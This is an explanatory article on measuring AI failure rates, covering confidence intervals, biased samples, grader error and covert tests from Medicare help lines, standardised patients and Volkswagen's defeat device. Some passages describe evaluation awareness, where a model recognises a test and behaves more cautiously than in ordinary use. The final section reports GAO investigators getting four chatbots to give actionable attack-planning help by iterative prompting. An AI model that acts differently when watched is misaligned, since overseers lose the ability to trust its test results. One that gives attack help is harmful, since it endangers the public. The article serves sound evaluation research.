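# Measuring how often deployed AI systems fail: tests without notice compared with published benchmarks

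## What a failure rate is and what a small sample can show

Companies that build AI models test them before release and publish some of the results, usually as benchmark scores. Regulators, journalists, researchers and campaign groups test the same models, often through the public app or website, and often without telling the company. Both kinds of testing produce what looks like a failure rate, but the two rates may differ. Whether the difference is meaningful depends on what each tester counted, how they chose the questions, how many they asked, and who marked the answers.

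A *failure* is an answer or action that breaks a standard the tester set before the test, such as a false statement or unsafe advice. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of units counted, where a unit may be an answer, a conversation, a user or a whole product. A tester who picks the standard after reading the answers can get almost any failure rate. In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026) therefore make setting the standard the first step of their method for accepting AI products. For example, they turn the wish that a fraud detector miss few frauds into a requirement that it catch at least 95% of them before they draw a sample.

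*Ordinary use* means the mix of requests that real users send to a deployed system, and *production traffic* means the real conversations that the system handles. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) explain in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that if every system faces the same tasks under the same conditions, differences in score should come from the systems themselves. The tasks don't have to resemble users' requests for that comparison to work. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* that such controlled tests often fail to capture how models perform in real settings. A score of 98% gives a failure rate of 2% on that benchmark's tasks, but applying that rate to ordinary use requires further argument.

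Burden and colleagues also sort tests by where the tasks come from. A tester can watch a system in real operation, draw a sample of tasks that represents real use, or design the tasks. Benchmark makers usually design their tasks, but many outside testers also design their prompts. If a journalist writes 50 tricky questions and secretly sends them to a chatbot, the test is realistic in one respect, because it uses the same chatbot as the public, but the journalist still chose the mix of questions.

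### One record, several rates

A hypothetical pharmacy chatbot serves 50 users in one week. They hold 200 conversations with it and receive 1,000 answers. A pharmacist reads every answer and finds 20 that are wrong, spread across 12 conversations held by 10 users.

| Unit | Units with a failure | Units counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Conversation | 12 | 200 | 6% |
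| User | 10 | 50 | 20% |

The pharmacy could advertise that 98% of the answers were sound while a newspaper reported that the chatbot had misinformed one customer in five, and both would be right. A reader can't convert one rate into another without the record. If wrong answers occurred at random, about 9.6% of five-answer conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁵). The actual share is 6% because wrong answers cluster in the same conversations. If one user had received all 20 wrong answers in a single long conversation, the rates would have been 2% per answer, 0.5% per conversation and 2% per user.

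*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example of this confusion from the document that Anthropic published with Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic put 328 harmful prompts to the model and reported four cases in which it gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users would care about the rate per response, because responses are what they receive, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate it.

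A failure rate can also be *conditional*, meaning that it covers only one kind of request. Suppose 100 of the pharmacy chatbot's 1,000 answers concerned drug interactions, and 15 of the 20 failures were among those 100. The conditional failure rate is then 15% for drug interactions and 5 in 900, or about 0.6%, for everything else. A tester who asks only about drug interactions will find a rate near 15%. That figure may be the most useful one for a patient who takes several medicines, but it would be a bad estimate of how often the chatbot fails across all 1,000 answers.

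### Notice to the developer, and recognition by the model

"Testing without notice" can mean that the developer doesn't know about the test, or that the model doesn't recognise it as a test. These call for different precautions.

An *announced evaluation* is a test that the developer knows about in advance and often helps to run. An *unannounced evaluation* is run without notice to the developer, and a *covert evaluation* is an unannounced one in which the tester also poses as an ordinary user. A company that has notice could fix the behaviour that the test covers, add a filter, or serve the tester's account a more careful version than the public gets. Notice can also affect the result without bad faith. For example, a company that expects a health test in March may bring forward a health update it had planned for April.

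*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The clues are in the prompt, such as exam wording, an unusually tidy scenario, or a criminal request cruder than a real criminal would make. Testing without telling the developer doesn't remove these clues. If a researcher pastes multiple-choice exam questions into a public app, the company has no notice, but the model can still recognize the test from the questions. A developer that replays real user conversations to its own model knows about the test, but the model may have few clues. OpenAI has used such replays in comparisons that measure how often its models take a conversation for a test.

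Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single cautious policy once it detects a test, all the answers that follow carry no more information than that one policy does. A thousand answers without a failure would show very precisely how the model behaves when it detects a test, but could reveal almost nothing about how it behaves at other times.

### The exact interval

Suppose a tester draws 60 prompts at random from the *sampling frame* (the list or source that supplies the prompts) and finds 3 failures, an observed rate of 5%. Another 60 prompts might have produced 1 failure, or 7. A *confidence interval* is the range of true failure rates compatible with the sample at a stated confidence level, usually 95%.

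If each answer fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, then the number of failures *X* in *n* answers follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, comes from trying out candidate values of *p* and discarding those that make the observed count too surprising. Start at the observed 5% and move upward. Higher true rates make a count as low as 3 less and less likely, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of 3 or fewer failures has dropped to 2.5%. Then move downward until the chance of 3 or more has dropped to 2.5%. In symbols, the limits solve

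$$P(X \ge k \mid p_{\text{lower}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_{\text{upper}}) = 0.025$$

When *k* is zero, the lower limit is zero. For 3 failures in 60, the interval runs from 1.0% to 13.9%. With sixty answers, a tester can distinguish a system that fails one time in twenty from one that fails one time in four, but not from one that fails one time in ten.

Many evaluations use a simpler method based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. The interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, with the observed rate used for *p*. For 3 failures in 60 answers, this gives −0.5% to 10.5%, although a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%, even though 60 answers without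 a failure don't prove that the system never fails.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to test intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated small test results from each, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The 92.5% is an average over all possible success rates, and coverage can be much lower when the failure rate is close to zero, as failure rates of interest often are. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 answers has a 37% chance of showing no failures, in which case the interval has zero width and excludes the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the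 time.

Bowyer and colleagues don't object to the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions. For smaller ones they recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation from 1927 that never has zero width or extends outside the range from 0 to 1, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For 3 failures in 60, the Wilson interval is 1.7% to 13.7%. They regard the exact interval as too wide in practice, which is a fair complaint if the aim is a typical error bar. But the exact interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, while the Wilson interval can do so less often at particular rates. For an upper limit on something dangerous, that guarantee seems worth the extra width.

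They also found that the bootstrap, which resamples the test's own results many times, gives intervals that are too narrow when the test is small. This is a problem for Albertini and colleagues, whose method relies on the bootstrap. Resampling 60 clean answers can only produce 60 clean answers, so the bootstrap also gives an interval of zero width when a test finds no failures.

All the intervals so far assume independent trials. Several prompts about one news story are not independent, so their *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information, is smaller than the number of prompts.

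### What a clean record proves

A test with no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and the derivation takes three lines. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. For 60 trials without a failure, the exact limit is 4.9%, and the approximation gives 5%. The two-sided interval from the last section would reach 6.0%, because it leaves 2.5% in the upper tail instead of 5%. One failure in the 60 trials would have raised the one-sided limit to 7.7%.

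So a tester who sends 60 prompts and finds nothing wrong can rule out, at this level of confidence, a system that fails one time in twenty. A system that fails one time in a hundred would pass the same test without a blemish 55% of the time. Ruling out rarer failures takes many more trials, as figures from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, and from Kaur make plain:

| To put the failure rate below | Clean trials needed |
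|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. A service that gives ten million answers a day would still fail a hundred times daily at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and showing that its rate is no higher than that would take about 300,000 independent trials without a single failure.

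*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the "rule of three" in the medical literature to 1975, and describes its use in drug regulation for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked, which chatbot testers should also ask when no failures are reported. If a grader notices only half of all failures, 60 answers without a reported failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 9.7% instead of 4.9%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves the bound again for software that reads financial documents, to show that zero observed errors never give a risk limit of zero.

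Clean results can still be informative. Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two hypotheses, that a model does harm at a stated rate or at half that rate. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on AdvBench is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate. It is then almost no evidence, and a single observed failure would shift belief more. A model that does harm once in a thousand requests would complete AdvBench with no failures 59% of the time.

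Comparing two systems' failure rates takes more data than bounding one system's rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails half as often as another, when the worse one fails 1% of the time. With as many prompts as AdvBench has, the chance is 23%. Comparisons between an outside test and a published score will therefore miss most gaps of that size unless both tests are large.

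### More data does not cure a bad sample

*Sampling error* is the scatter that comes from having tested some requests and not others. It shrinks as the sample grows. *Bias* is a consistent error in one direction, and it stays where it is. Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose a tester of the pharmacy chatbot is especially interested in drug interactions and writes half of the prompts about them, though they make up a tenth of prompts in ordinary use. The expected failure rate in the test is then half of 15% (the rate for drug interactions) plus half of 0.6% (the rate for other prompts), or 7.8%, compared with 2% in ordinary use. With 200 prompts, the interval around this estimate is wide. With 200,000, it runs from 7.7% to 7.9%, which could make the tester very confident in a figure nearly four times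 too high for ordinary use.

The best-known example comes from surveys of COVID-19 vaccine uptake. In *Are We There Yet?*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three American surveys: one run through Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week, one by the Census Bureau with about 75,000, and one by Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000. The two largest overestimated uptake relative to the official count. Harvard (2021) reported that by the end of May 2021, the Facebook survey put uptake at 70% when the true figure was 53%. A random sample of about nine people would have had the same mean squared error as this 17-point miss. The version published in *Nature*, *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, describes this as an instance of the "big data paradox", in which the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number as a biased sample grows.

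In India, too, a larger survey was less accurate than a smaller one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents missed the official vaccination rate by 37 percentage points on average, while one with 2,700 missed it by 14, which is still a large error.

Kaur argues that a perfect benchmark score puts no limit at all on the failure rate in use without some assumption that links test prompts to real ones. If a model fails on only one kind of request, and a benchmark contains almost no such requests while ordinary use consists mostly of them, the model can score perfectly and fail most of its users. To measure how much test prompts differ from real ones in one case, Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of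 chats. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur cautions that such benchmarks imitate attackers, so their prompts could differ greatly from ordinary requests and still be close to real attacks, of which no large public collection seems to exist.

A tester with access to real traffic can avoid much of this. Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, describe an audit at the cancer registry of British Columbia, which uses language models to identify pathology reports of reportable tumours. They drew reports at random from the registry's own stream and had experts classify them without knowing what any software had decided. They set the sample size in advance at 1,506 reports, based on an expected expert accuracy of 98%, a tolerated difference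 of 2 percentage points and a 97.5% chance of reaching a verdict.

The auditors sampled only reports that an older rule-based program had already marked as reportable tumours, so the result covers the models' performance only on those reports and excludes any tumours the older program had missed.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A *grader*, which may be a person or, increasingly, another language model, has to decide whether each answer is a failure. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat a model's grades as correct or adjust them with rules of thumb, although these models both miss failures and mark acceptable answers as failures.

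Two numbers describe a grader. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the grader marks as failures. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that the grader passes. The observed failure rate mixes the failures caught with the good answers wrongly marked:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Suppose a system has a true failure rate of 1%, and its grader has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Among 10,000 answers, the grader catches 90 of the 100 failures and wrongly marks 297 of the 9,900 acceptable answers as failures. The observed rate is 387 in 10,000, or 3.9%, which is nearly four times the true rate, and fewer than a quarter of the marked answers are real failures. False alarms inflate the rate this much because failures are rare. When failures are common, missed failures can outnumber false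 alarms, so the same grader would give an observed rate of 46.5% if the true rate were 50%.

Anyone who knows the grader's error rates can run the formula backwards. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models as graders:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

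With the numbers above this is 0.0087 divided by 0.87, which gives back 1%.

The correction requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1. Its denominator is the amount above 1, called Youden's *J*. A grader that marks answers at random has a *J* of zero, so its marks can't be used to estimate the failure rate. When *J* is only slightly above zero, the correction greatly magnifies small errors, since the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/*J*². The correction can also produce a negative failure rate. If the same grader had reported a 2% failure rate, the formula would have put the true rate at −1.1%, because false alarms alone should have produced about 3%.

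For rare failures, the quantity that matters most is specificity, and a tester can learn it only by having people check a *calibration set* of answers. Suppose the true specificity was 98% instead of 97%. The observed 3.9% then corrects to 2.1%. If it was 96%, the corrected rate falls below zero. Lee and colleagues therefore build the uncertainty of the calibration set into the interval. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate *θ* is

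$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_{\text{ok}}} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_{\text{fail}}}\right]$$

where *p̂* is the observed rate among *n* graded answers, and *m*ₒₖ and *m*_fail are the numbers of acceptable and failed answers in the calibration set. Let the grader mark 2,000 answers, and let people check 200 acceptable answers and 50 failures. Ignoring the calibration terms, the estimate is 1% plus or minus 1 point. With them, it is 1% plus or minus 2.9 points. Almost nine tenths of the variance comes from those 200 acceptable answers, and grading another 100,000 by machine would barely help.

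A grader's error rates may also differ from one system to the next. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of answers changes, as long as the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Under that condition, one could safely calibrate a grader once and use it on many models. Fiedler (2026) tested the condition in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic benchmark, one grader had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from one small model and 0.09 for answers from another. Reusing a calibration across models on these questions led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better. In simulations with a weak grader and a large enough mismatch, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one.

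Even a small mismatch can make an improvement look like a decline. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new version of a system passes 65% of its tasks, a real improvement of 2 percentage points. If the grader is 3 points less likely to recognise the new version's good answers, the result appears to be a decline of a quarter of a point. More tasks would only make the decline look more certain. Fiedler advises measuring *J* separately for each model and publishing both values and the difference between them. *Boundedly Bad Judges* instead builds limits on the grader's error rates into the estimate.

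Published results use little of this. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for computing such intervals, notes that people mostly report evaluation scores as if they were exact measurements. The statistical methods it uses are all decades old. Kaur asks developers who report a safety test with no failures to state the unit, the exact counts, the number of answers per prompt, how strongly those answers are related, and the resulting upper limit on the failure rate. In nine documents published by developers of leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

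## Earlier tests without notice: help lines, doctors and diesel cars

Long before chatbots, investigators called help lines posing as customers, sent actors to doctors with invented complaints, and fitted ordinary cars with instruments to measure their exhaust emissions on public roads. Three of these tests are useful here because the same service or product had also been measured under official or announced conditions.

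### Test calls to Medicare

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Staff on its help line, 1-800-MEDICARE, answer questions by searching for a written script and reading from it. In July 2004 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, placed 420 calls to the line. According to GAO's *Medicare* (2004), staff answered 256 calls accurately (61%) and 122 inaccurately (29%), and callers got no answer on the other 42 (10%).

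The callers asked only six questions, 70 times each. GAO had first written 20 questions based on the 100 topics that came up most often on the help line. It showed these, with its proposed answers, to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. CMS did not object to the answers and named the script that staff should use for each question. GAO then chose six of the 20 and timed the calls to match the line's usual traffic over the day and the week. CMS and one of its two contractors knew that calls were coming, but not when or which questions GAO would ask. The staff who answered the phone did not know about the test.

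GAO set its scoring rules in advance. For a question about electric wheelchairs, an accurate answer had to say both that a doctor must prescribe the chair and that the patient pays part of the price. CMS objected that an answer with only one of these facts was incomplete, not inaccurate. GAO replied that the patient's share was at least $1,000, so omitting it would mislead the caller.

GAO's totals and percentages give these counts:

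| Question | Accurate | Inaccurate | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drug discount card is cheapest? | 53 | 10 | 7 |
| Does this income qualify for a $600 credit? | 14 | 55 | 1 |
| Can someone with a private top-up policy get a discount card? | 57 | 11 | 2 |
| Should my husband enrol in Part B (cover for doctors' services) now? | 41 | 29 | 0 |
| Electric wheelchair and eye test (two questions, 140 calls) | 91 | 17 | 32 |

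The $600 question caused most of the errors. The caller described a mother with three sources of income, one of which, a life insurance payout, didn't count towards the limit. Staff needed a second script to find that out, and most of them added up all three sources.

If the 420 calls were independent, the 95% interval for accuracy would run from about 56% to 66%. But calls about the same question depend on the same script, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the six questions were a random sample of everything callers ask, the differences in accuracy between them would imply an effective sample size of only about 30 calls and an interval from roughly 38% to 84%. GAO wrote that its results applied only to the calls it made.

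CMS's own figure for that July was 89%, 28 points above GAO's, based on about 7,350 real calls evaluated by its main contractor. GAO's disguise probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because the contractor listened to live calls or recordings, so the staff answering also had little sign of which calls counted. The two tests differed more in their questions and scoring. The contractor heard the real mix of questions, and an incomplete answer could pass under its checklist.

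An incomplete answer was possible only on the wheelchair and Part B questions, so at most 46 of the 122 inaccurate answers were just incomplete. Counting all 46 as accurate and leaving out the calls that nobody answered raises the accuracy rate to 80%. Leaving out the $600 question as well raises it to 93%, above the agency's figure. This is very generous, because in 20 of those 46 calls staff said that enrolment was a personal decision and gave no answer. Still, the scoring rule, the unanswered calls and one hard question could account for the whole gap without any change in how staff behaved.

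Similar gaps appeared in other tests. In April 2004 a consultant working for CMS placed 49 calls about new drug benefits and found that staff answered between 39% and 69% of the questions accurately, while routine monitoring of all topics that month showed 94% accuracy. In 2006 GAO repeated its test with 500 calls and five questions, but counted incomplete answers separately. Staff answered about two-thirds of the calls accurately and completely, and only about 3% of the answers were incomplete. The same year the White House (2006) reported 93% accuracy, based on a random sample of hundreds of real calls a month. Incomplete answers were too few to explain much of that gap, so the choice of questions is a likelier cause.

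GAO's method measures accuracy in service, meaning what a caller has learned by the time the call ends. Half of the 42 unanswered calls in 2004 failed because the line transferred them to closed offices, and another 16 because the line cut out. No exam for staff would have found either problem. New staff had to score at least 90% on a written exam before they took calls, but even an accurate score was a poor guide to what happened on the phone, partly because fewer than half of the exam's 52 questions tested whether they could pick the right script.

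### Actors visiting doctors

Test calls alone can't show whether a bad answer on the phone came from ignorance or carelessness. Health researchers separate the two by testing the same doctors twice. They describe a patient in an interview and ask what the doctor would do, and they also send a *standardised patient*, an actor trained to present the same invented case to every doctor, without saying which visit is the test.

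For *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (2015), Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues tested 340 health practitioners in rural Bihar, India, first in an interview and then with an actor. Of these, 80% had no medical qualification. In the interview, every practitioner worked through two written cases, a two-year-old with diarrhoea and a child with severe pneumonia. One researcher read out scripted replies while another recorded the practitioner's questions. The researchers then randomly assigned each practitioner an actor who presented one of the two cases, diarrhoea for 178 practitioners and pneumonia for 162. The actor played a father who had come without his child.

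The right treatment for the diarrhoea case was oral rehydration salts, which are cheap and widely available, and no unnecessary drugs.

| What practitioners did | Written case | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea: offered rehydration salts, with or without other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Diarrhoea: gave potentially harmful drugs and no salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Diarrhoea: fully correct treatment | 3.5% | 0% |
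| Pneumonia: fully correct treatment | 8.8% | 13.0% |
| Pneumonia: gave drugs but no antibiotic | 11.8% | 14.8% |

Harmful prescribing for diarrhoea was 51 percentage points higher with actors than on paper, a gap far larger than sampling error would explain. The exact confidence intervals run from about 65% to 78% with actors and from about 17% to 26% on paper. Most of these practitioners knew about oral rehydration salts but didn't offer them. The average visit lasted 1.6 minutes.

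The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a failure, though. If anything short of fully correct treatment counts, the failure rate was 96.5% in the interview and 100% with actors. Most practitioners who named the salts in the interview also added antibiotics or other drugs that the child didn't need.

For pneumonia, Mohanan and colleagues found little difference between the two tests, and suggest that practitioners may take that illness more seriously. But the share who gave an antibiotic fell from 84% on paper to 64% with actors, mainly because 21% of practitioners gave the actor no treatment. Some of that may have been good judgement, since a third of them asked the father to bring the child in. The right response also included sending the child to hospital, but the study didn't record whether practitioners did so.

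Other studies have found large gaps with adult patients. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes work in China and Delhi in which researchers sent the actors first, then gave the same doctors a written version of the case some weeks later. The doctors ordered a chest X-ray or sputum test more often on paper, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* explains that interviewers in the rural Chinese study told doctors to proceed as they would with a real patient. The gap there therefore isn't simply due to doctors giving textbook answers because nobody had asked what they usually do.

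### Keeping testers consistent and hidden

If an actor describes the illness differently at each clinic, the doctors don't all face the same test. The main protection is to keep the opening complaint and the answers to likely questions the same every time. In Bihar, researchers interviewed the actors immediately after each visit, before they could forget what the practitioner had asked and prescribed. The actor played a father who came without his sick child, so no child was at risk and nobody had to fake a physical sign. Families in India often seek treatment this way, so the visit wouldn't have looked odd.

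GAO took similar care with its callers. It tried out each question on the phone before settling the wording. It gave callers a sheet of personal details to use if staff asked, and told them to answer "I don't know" to anything else. It also prepared four versions of the discount card question, with different drugs, pharmacies and towns, so that staff wouldn't recognise the call.

Training should make the actors consistent and convincing, and researchers can check whether they were convincing by asking practitioners afterwards if they suspected anyone. The main article on the Bihar study does not report how long the actors trained or how often they were detected. These omissions matter, but detection is unlikely to have created the gap for diarrhoea, because a practitioner who recognised the actor would presumably have behaved more as in the interview. If one in twenty did so, harmful prescribing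 to unrecognised actors would have been about 75%, not 72%, and the gap would have been slightly wider. The practitioners had also agreed in advance to a disguised visit within two months, which would have given them a reason to be careful with strangers.

Inconsistent acting is harder to dismiss. If some actors playing the father made the child sound worse than the script did, practitioners might have prescribed some of the extra drugs in response. A study can check this by recording visits, or by sending two actors with the same case to one practitioner and comparing the results.

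### Volkswagen on the road

Doctors who prescribe badly to a stranger usually aren't trying to deceive an examiner, but Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars to do so.

American cars have to meet limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, in a laboratory test where the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds. Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment on board (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). The limit for these cars was 0.043 grams per kilometre. The team rented two of them and got the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer had a chance to prepare them. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid for the work. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team,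 put the funding at about $69,000 and said the cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Yet both passed the standard test at the Californian regulator's laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre respectively. The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The BMW stayed around or below the limit on every route except a mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

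Thompson and colleagues had checked several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The team started each road test with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions. When they ran the portable equipment beside the laboratory's on the Passat, the two gave 0.015 and 0.018 grams per kilometre, far too close for instrument error to explain the high readings on the road. The two Volkswagens also exceeded the limit on a route through Los Angeles that was nearly the same as the one from which engineers had developed the laboratory cycle. The BMW mostly met the limit on the same roads, so it was possible to meet it in ordinary driving.

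The team didn't accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be injecting less cleaning fluid so that owners could refill the tank less often. They were also right to confine their conclusions to the three cars, because two high emitters out of three gives an exact interval of 9% to 99% for the share of high emitters on the road, which is almost no information. But they had found a huge discrepancy within each of two cars, and manufacturers install the same software in every car of a model, so even a tiny sample can reveal a design fault, though not how common it is. A later report by the council (ICCT, 2014) combined these results with European data to cover 15 cars and 97 trips.

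The explanation came out the following year, when the US Environmental Protection Agency issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, emissions were up to 40 times the standard.

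Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out the detection method from the code in the cars' engine computers. The laboratory cycle is public and always the same, so anyone can calculate how far a car under test will have travelled after each second. The software stored these distances as curves, compared the car's progress with them, and treated a close match as a test. A blog summary of their work, jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017), reports that 406 of the 924 software versions they successfully analysed contained such a check. A version for the Passat from December 2014, some months after the West Virginia report, also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which does not need to turn when a car is on rollers.

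Regulators also tested cars that had been in use for years, but they put those on the rollers too. As with the vaccine surveys, more of these tests would have made the estimate more precise but still wrong. In UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who analysed the code, said of testing on rollers, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore."

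The road measurements showed that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but the code was needed to show that the difference depended on whether the software classified the drive as a test.

### Where chatbots differ

GAO used its old method on chatbots in 2026, and other testers have borrowed from all three designs. The most obvious difference is that a tester can send a chatbot thousands of prompts in a day for very little money, whereas GAO's 420 calls took three weeks and each practitioner in Bihar saw one actor. A sample of six questions is therefore harder to justify. Asking 420 different questions once each is usually better than asking six questions 70 times, unless the aim is to measure how much the answers to one question vary.

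Tests that are easy to repeat can also mislead. The help line had more than 2,000 staff, so a caller who got a bad answer could ring back and reach someone better informed. Users of a chatbot usually reach copies of the same model, so if it lacks some information, everyone who asks for it may get a bad answer. In this respect a chatbot is more like the Jetta. But the West Virginia team could drive the same Jetta again the next day, whereas a developer can replace a chatbot's model overnight, so a tester may be unable to check a surprising result on the same system.

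The Bihar design can be adapted fairly well to chatbots. A tester can give a chatbot the same medical problem as an exam question and as a worried parent's message, then compare the answers. The size of the gap in Bihar doesn't predict the size of the gap for a chatbot, because a chatbot isn't rushed by waiting patients and doesn't earn money from the drugs it recommends. It may do worse on the parent's message for a different reason, such as a missing detail that the exam question includes.

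Tests of chatbots also need a different disguise. An actor posing as a patient has to look and sound like one, while a chatbot has mainly the text and whatever the service knows about the account to go on. That makes the tester's job easier in some ways, but a model can pick up on phrasing that no human would notice. Volkswagen's engineers had to write a rule for recognising the test, whereas a language model may learn to recognise one during training without anybody intending it. There may then be no line of code to show that it does, as there was for the cars.

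## Investigators posing as ordinary users: the US government's 2026 test and the CCDH tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested the AI chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators posed as ordinary users and asked for help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four chatbots refused some requests but later gave information that GAO judged good enough to act on. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the AI companies did not know about the test. When GAO callers tested Medicare's help line in 2004, its managers knew that test calls were coming.

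The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, has run larger tests than GAO's, counting hundreds of responses rather than four platforms. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds. Both organisations sent only dangerous requests, which are a small part of ordinary use, so they measured conditional failure rates, which apply only to such requests.

### How GAO ran its test

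GAO chose the platforms that Americans used most, based on survey and web traffic data (MeriTalk, *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, 2026). Investigators used Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026).

With the help of experts, GAO picked two scenarios: a mass-casualty attack and an attack on the power grid that would damage the economy. It then randomly assigned two platforms to each. Only six assignments were possible, but choosing one at random kept investigators from giving the easier scenario to a platform they expected to fail. GAO calls the platforms A to D and has not disclosed which is which.

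*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They started on free accounts and later paid for three of the four services to get higher usage limits. They planned to stop each test when the platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Every platform gave such information in less than 12 hours.

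The GAO investigators first tried existing prompts from government, nonprofit and academic sources. None of these made any of the four platforms fail, so if GAO had stopped there, it would have reported no failures. The investigators then wrote new questions in response to each platform's answers, and all four platforms failed. Developers can train their models on published prompts, so a model's refusal of those prompts is weak evidence about how it handles new ones. Volkswagen's cars also did well on an emissions test whose details were public, though nothing suggests that the AI companies set out to cheat as Volkswagen did.

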